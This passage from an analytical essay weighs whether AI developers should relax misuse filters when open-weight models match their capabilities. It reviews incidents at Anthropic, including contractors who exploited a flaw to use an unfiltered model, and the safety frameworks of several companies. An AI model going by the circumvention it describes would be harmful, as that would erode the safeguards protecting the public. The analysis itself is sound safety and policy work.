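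The filters were off for eleven months and apparently nothing happened, but the sample is too small to show that they were unnecessary. If none of 50,000 people tried to misuse the model, the true rate could still be as high as 6 in 100,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Among 100 million users of a public model, that would be 6,000 people. The workers also had tasks to do and probably didn't know the filters were off. If a company announced that it had removed its biological filters, it would attract people looking for a model without them.

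A second incident on the same platforms involved a stronger model. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The company said finding the filter gap had made it think other similar problems were more likely.

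Both incidents reduce the difference between closed and open-weight models, because a filter that isn't running gives no more protection than one an attacker has deleted. But Anthropic could still search eleven months of transcripts and cut off access to Mythos Preview in an afternoon, neither of which a company could do if it discovered a similar mistake in a model that people had downloaded.

Anthropic kept control of Mythos Preview's weights throughout, so the 90-minute response ended the problem. The Next Web notes that other developers have published nothing comparable about their safeguards. This doesn't mean they have had fewer failures, and Anthropic should not look worse than they do merely because it checked and told people.

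### The autumn's wave of software flaws

In October 2026, researchers and companies disclosed so many serious software flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He based this on GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached about the same hacking ability. More than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public sign of harm. He expected a release of Mythos Preview to lead to more security incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a step change.

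Lambert reconsidered his argument after the October disclosures. He largely stands by it but says he is nervous about it and is no expert in cybersecurity. He expects an expensive period of repair for the whole software industry, and now thinks "fine" was a poor word for it. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who predicted instability but not disaster.

How much of this has to do with open-weight models is mostly conjecture:

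| Event | Known link to a particular model |
| --- | --- |
| A web page that could steal files from Firefox users | Epoch AI's researchers built it with GLM-5.3, as a test |
| Disclosures of critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and one in GitLab | None given. Lambert sees them as a sign that AI's cyber risks have arrived |
| Suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance | None given. Lambert notes that the industry has a long history of hacks |

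The only firm attribution is for something that harmed nobody, and the disclosures aren't attacks either. People usually disclose a flaw so that others can fix it, and defenders also use AI to search for flaws, so a wave of disclosures could mean that defenders are getting ahead. It could also give attackers a list of targets until everyone has installed the fixes. Lambert mentions reports that security teams are strained, which he interprets as a sign that the system is working.

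If Lambert's original argument is right, it strengthens the case for relaxing safeguards. It implies that *m* − *n* in the earlier formula, the help an attacker gets from one working model, is small, so a second model of the same strength would add little through awareness or switching.

But a month without visible disaster is weak evidence. Attackers need time to turn a new model into working attacks, and victims may not discover a break-in for months. Even when they do, the damage rarely shows whether the attacker used a model, or which one. Lambert calls the warnings about open-weight models a falsifiable prediction. A collapse of basic services would be visible, but a 20% rise in successful break-ins caused by open-weight models would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary bad year.

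## Expert and developer judgements: who treats parity as a reason to relax safeguards

Companies have to decide how strictly to guard their models long before anyone can tell whether open-weight models have increased harm. Some have stated in advance how a rival's less guarded model would affect that decision. By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published safety frameworks, which set out how they judge severe risks and what protection each level of risk requires. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen compare their models with competitors' in some way.

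### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, has a section on marginal risk. It covers the case where another developer releases a model that OpenAI would rate "High" or "Critical" for danger, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then require less protection for its own models in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer did this.
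- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- Its own safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

If the rival is an open-weight model, the last condition requires almost nothing. Someone running GLM-5.3 at home faces only refusal training, which they can remove, so a closed model with one weak filter would still be "more protective". The condition about overall risk is therefore the main constraint, and judging whether it is met means answering the same question as in the argument from parity. Williams and colleagues point out that companies don't explain in their frameworks how they would make this judgement.

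The clause was controversial from the start. Fortune (2025) listed it among the parts of the new framework that drew criticism.

OpenAI may not keep the clause on rivals when it rewrites the framework. In May 2026, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, it announced the rewrite (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It had concluded that the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In late September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

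OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rates Astra as the company's first model with Critical hacking ability and describes stronger safeguards for its release. The best open-weight models were about half a year behind on hacking, so OpenAI had no equally capable rival to cite as a reason to relax safeguards. The stronger safeguards therefore don't show that OpenAI has rejected the argument from parity.

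### Comparing with rivals when rating the danger

OpenAI's clause applies once a model has a high danger rating. Meta and Microsoft consider other models earlier, while deciding how dangerous their own model is, and Amazon may do so too. The table shows the policies as of October 2025.

| Company | What it compares its model with | What an equally capable open-weight model could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
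| OpenAI | Another developer's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could lower its own safeguards, on four conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with weaker security | It could protect its weights less strictly against theft |
| Meta | A world without this particular model | The model might no longer count as a "critical" risk |
| Microsoft | Tools and information now available, including open-weight models | The model's measured uplift would be smaller |
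| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | The same, if "tools" includes AI models |

Meta applies its highest rating only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe wouldn't happen without that model. Suppose two models can each supply the one piece of advice that an attacker lacks. If either model were unavailable, the attacker could use the other, so neither uniquely enables the attack. Read literally, the test would give neither model the highest rating, even though removing both would prevent the attack. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

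Outsiders would also find it harder to notice this kind of comparison. OpenAI promises to announce when a rival's release leads it to lower its safeguards. If a company makes the comparison while rating a model, the model gets a lower rating from the start, so the company has no reduction in safeguards to announce.

Google DeepMind's clause is easier to defend because it concerns the security of the weights. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets a copy with no filters, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. If the two models are equally capable, preventing the theft denies the attacker little beyond the added benefit of using both together. The filters on a public service also affect the many customers who would never steal or download a model, so open weights are a weaker reason for removing those filters.

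Google DeepMind went further in the February 2025 version of its framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still says that some measures have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic first allowed itself an exception to its restrictions in 2023. It could loosen them in an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments.

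The exception later became much broader. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covers the case where another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it might then lower its own requirements because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation but, unlike OpenAI, didn't promise to stay more protective than the rival.

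This is close to the full argument from parity. It assumes that the rival's behaviour makes the added risk small, although attackers might not know about the rival's model or be able to switch to it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. These include filters at least as robust as its first-generation ones, exemptions for trusted users, and continued testing for jailbreaks. Anthropic says the details may change but the protection will stay as strong or get stronger. The policy makes no exception for when an equally capable open-weight model is available.

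One reason may be that Anthropic's main biological scenario, as it explained when revising its security rules in May 2025, involves large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. Removing the filters from a public service would give far more people such access than either a jailbreak or theft.

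The new policy still allows arguments from marginal risk, but it makes them harder to use quietly. Anthropic promises to say when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its share of the industry's risk is limited. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and uses marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
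- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The trust is an external body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

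These rules would make it awkward for Anthropic to fool itself, though it still judges whether the argument played a "major role". The promises can also change, and Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026. thezvi takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or otherwise get around it. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous, even if it hasn't technically crossed a threshold.

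The policy's larger gap is hacking. Version 2.2 listed hacking as a capability to keep under assessment, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed references to it in February. The company still has hacking filters and rules against misuse, but it could loosen those filters without breaking its plan for biological ones. Most of the evidence of near-parity comes from hacking, where filters also hinder defenders most. So the argument for relaxing filters because of parity is most tempting in hacking, where the policy constrains Anthropic least. The policy is firmest on biological filters, where that argument has the least evidence behind it.

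### Fixed and moving baselines

Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds also weaken the argument from parity, though less obviously, because they compare a model with older tools rather than with current open-weight models. For novel weapons, Anthropic asks what a team could do with a model that it couldn't do with the best AI of 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021.

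Some invented numbers show why the date matters. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing some task with 2021 tools, 11% with today's best open-weight model and 12% with a new closed model:

| Baseline | Chance with baseline | Chance with closed model | Measured uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools of 2021 | 5% | 12% | 7 percentage points |
| Tools available now | 11% | 12% | 1 percentage point |

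The closed model stays at 7 points under the fixed baseline, no matter how many open-weight models come out, but it would look almost harmless under Microsoft's baseline of currently available tools. If another company then released an open-weight model with a 13% success rate, the next closed model could reach 14% and still add only 1 point.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because developers can't use it to measure how much their safeguards achieve now. A company could therefore keep paying for filters that no longer prevent anything. It seems sensible to use the fixed baseline to decide when a model is dangerous and the current one to estimate how much a particular safeguard reduces that danger.

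OpenAI's hacking tiers are less clear on this point. The lowest tier includes help equivalent to "publicly available resources", and an open-weight model is such a resource. The next tier covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" for small organisations. If an open-weight model has already removed a bottleneck, someone at OpenAI could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists. The wording allows this reading, though nothing suggests that OpenAI uses it.

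### Anthropic's risk ratings in August 2026

Anthropic published its second risk report under the new policy in August 2026. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the report's four risk ratings rose, though neither went above "low". The rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons also rose, after Anthropic disclosed that its filters had been off for some contractors for eleven months. The rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", but with less confidence.

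Under Anthropic's policy, these ratings should not depend on open-weight models, because each one is for the absolute risk that remains after the company's own safeguards. thezvi says that the report also considers marginal risk separately. A company that rates its absolute risk as low has little need to argue that its rivals' models are just as risky.

Absolute risk would go up when filters fail even if every attacker could have downloaded an equally good model, so the change in the biological rating does not prove that Anthropic thinks its filters still matter when open-weight models are available.

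Anthropic gave the "low" ratings to models that have safeguards, so the ratings don't support removing those safeguards either. thezvi also finds it odd that hacking isn't one of the report's main threats, which means the report doesn't rate the area where the case for relaxing filters is strongest. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the report but didn't, and thezvi thinks it should next time.

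### GovAI's warnings

Williams and colleagues think assessing marginal risk is generally sensible. But they object to comparing with competitors, which they consider hard to do well and dangerous even when companies do it perfectly.

Before a company relaxes its safeguards because of a rival's model, it has to establish that the model is dangerous enough to matter, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own wouldn't raise total risk. It could get any of these wrong, because companies exaggerate their models' performance, keep some safeguards secret and have trouble assessing even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, for example, it still hadn't determined whether the model needed them. A company that wants to save money will also be inclined to overrate the rival's model and underrate the rival's safeguards.

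Much of this applies less to open-weight rivals. Anyone can download the model, test it for as long as they like and see what it refuses. It has no filters, so none can be hidden from testers. The remaining danger is that a company looking for parity could choose convenient tests, such as DeepSeek's benchmarks, which made V4-Pro look much closer to closed models than CAISI's did. Total risk is just as hard to judge, because it depends on how attackers behave.

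Williams and colleagues also describe how standards could erode through a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. If a rival releases open-weight models, that standard is very low.

The other is slow accumulation. Suppose five companies each make two decisions that raise total risk by 4%, an increase they consider too small to matter. Total risk then rises by about 48% (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48), although no single decision added more than 4%. Williams and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep".

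A company that relaxes its safeguards might also be held liable in court. Williams and colleagues compare it to a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without that mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, so a developer couldn't always defend itself by arguing that the harm would have happened anyway. A developer that had removed an existing safeguard would have an especially weak case, because it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues leave the full legal analysis to others.

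### What one company's restraint achieves

Developers' best argument concerns competition. In its current policy, Anthropic describes safety as a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses customers and influence and can do less safety research. The world might then be less safe than if the careful company had kept going. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to plan for.

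Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real. They initially disliked Anthropic's February rewrite, mainly because it dropped the implied promise to pause when risks became unacceptable, but later came to see it more favourably. They would rather a company admit its limits than leave promises in place that it won't honour. They still worry that competitors will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing the kind of reports Anthropic offers in return.

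The strength of this argument depends on how much a company would lose by restraining itself. It could lose its place among the leaders by pausing development, or by building defences able to stop a state's spies from stealing its weights. It would lose far less by running a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens, which turns away few paying customers. Anthropic seems to apply the argument roughly this way, since it keeps the filters in its own plan and puts the most expensive security among its recommendations for the whole industry.

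Hacking filters fall somewhere in between. They also block legitimate work, and a security company whose requests are repeatedly refused may well switch to an open-weight model. A developer could then argue that its filters had driven customers away and made them less safe without hindering attackers. That is a reason to try giving verified professionals fuller access before removing the filters for everyone.

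Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is clearly better and costs about the same to run. An open-weight developer could prompt such an improvement by showing, for instance, how to remove dangerous biological information from training data without making the model less useful.

These policies show what companies were willing to commit to publicly at a certain date, with limited information and a commercial interest in the answer. They are not evidence about attackers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both found it plausible that a rival's unguarded model could make their own safeguards less useful, but neither published an estimate of how much less useful.

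### What the EU allows

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. It distinguishes safety measures, such as filters, from security measures, which protect the weights from theft. According to Williams and colleagues, developers seem to be allowed to consider open models when deciding how well to secure their weights, but it is less clear whether they may do the same with filters. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the brief, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the text itself is probably ambiguous. Treating safety and security measures differently would make sense, for the same reason that Google DeepMind's clause is easier to defend.

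OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with the Code. OpenAI commits in it not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection to bring them down. It counts contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as a severe harm. The commitment limits absolute risk, so a rival's riskier model wouldn't by itself excuse a breach. Much still depends on what level of risk OpenAI considers acceptable.

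### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, there were reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies responded with a letter supporting open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied this. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that a ban on business use would do nothing about misuse because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US companies.

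Amodei thinks that dangerous open-weight models may pose more risk than closed ones, because developers have so little control over them after release. He wants mandatory testing for hacking, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released, open or closed. He says such testing would have to be global and include China to work.

He agrees with the letter that open weights help competition and give customers more control. He rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with common materials, while vaccines take years to make and distribute even when everything goes well.

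If broad access did help defenders more than attackers, a closed developer would have a reason to relax its filters whether or not an open-weight model had reached parity. This argument seems much stronger for hacking than for biology, because a company can fix a software flaw within days of a model finding it, but nobody can immunize people against a new virus that fast.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues for open models at the frontier. It warns that if the best models are always closed, everyone else will depend on a few large companies for an essential technology they can't inspect or adapt. It also argues that protection shouldn't rest on the model alone, since, for example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders and software companies can fix flaws. It therefore holds that restrictions should require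 confident evidence of harm. The essay found such evidence lacking as of August 2025 and judged that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages.

That judgement now looks wrong for hacking, given the break-ins Anthropic has since documented. For biology, the trial evidence is still too uncertain to confirm or refute it.

Even so, the essay concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than its closed equivalent, and that the restrictions OpenAI and Anthropic place on their models measurably lower several kinds of risk. A leading critic of Anthropic's industry-wide caution and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, therefore both think that closed models' safeguards have some effect, and both are open to requiring outside evaluation before release. They disagree about whether the difference justifies keeping the best models closed.

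They disagree largely about who has the burden of proof. The essay puts it on people who want to restrict a technology. A closed developer could use the same principle to demand proof that its filters prevent harm before using them. Amodei would have the developer test the model first. The burden should probably fall on whoever wants to remove a filter, because removing it can give attackers help that the developer can't take back, while leaving it on for another few months mostly slows some customers down. The harms are more evenly balanced for hacking filters that block most defenders' requests.

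### Forecasts of AI-enabled attacks

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major terrorist attack using AI, whether cyber, biological or chemical. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen, whereas companies and campaigners rarely say what would prove them wrong. Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, is a co-author. The paper's coverage of distributors is useful for this question because a host that doesn't check requests can undo much of the protection a developer built.

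A single attack would provide only limited evidence about which experts are right. Suppose one group thinks that 80% of serious AI-enabled attacks will involve an open-weight model, and another thinks 40%. If the first attack involved an open-weight model, that would only double the odds that the first group was right (0.8 ÷ 0.4). If it involved only closed models, that would triple the odds that the second group was right (0.6 ÷ 0.2). Investigators also might never learn which model the attackers used.

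Surveys can gather many forecasts without waiting for an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) about future losses from cybercrime, among other things. Such totals can't show what a closed model's safeguards contribute, since losses might rise because of open-weight models, closed models or causes unrelated to AI. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) addressed safeguards more directly by asking about them together with biological risk. That survey dates from July 2025, before the release of the open-weight models that now come close to leading closed ones.

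To test the argument from parity, researchers would need to ask survey respondents to forecast the same harm twice, once assuming closed developers keep their safeguards and once assuming they remove them. Both forecasts would assume that today's open-weight models are available.

Forecasters might still be wrong. They expected AI to more than double the share of novices who finished the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial, but no such benefit appeared, at least in a trial of that size.

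Estimates of total risk are even less reliable, because they multiply many uncertain numbers. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from GovAI, uses past attacks, a forecasting survey and expert interviews to estimate the six parameters of its model. These include the number of people with the means and intent to attack and the number who might die in a resulting epidemic. If each parameter could be off by a factor of two in either direction and the errors are independent, the final estimate could easily be off by a factor of about 5.5 (2 to the power of √6). If all six errors push the estimate in the same direction, it would be off by a factor of 64.

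Comparing two policies is easier than estimating total risk, because most of the parameters are the same under both and cancel out. If removing a filter raises attackers' technical success rate from 2% to 2.2% and changes nothing else, expected harm rises by 10%, regardless of the number of attackers or how deadly the epidemic would be. Experts could therefore agree on a safeguard's effect while disagreeing greatly about the total danger. They would still need a rough estimate of that total to decide whether preventing the 10% increase justifies the filter's drawbacks. For an attack that could kill millions, even a low estimate might be enough to justify them.
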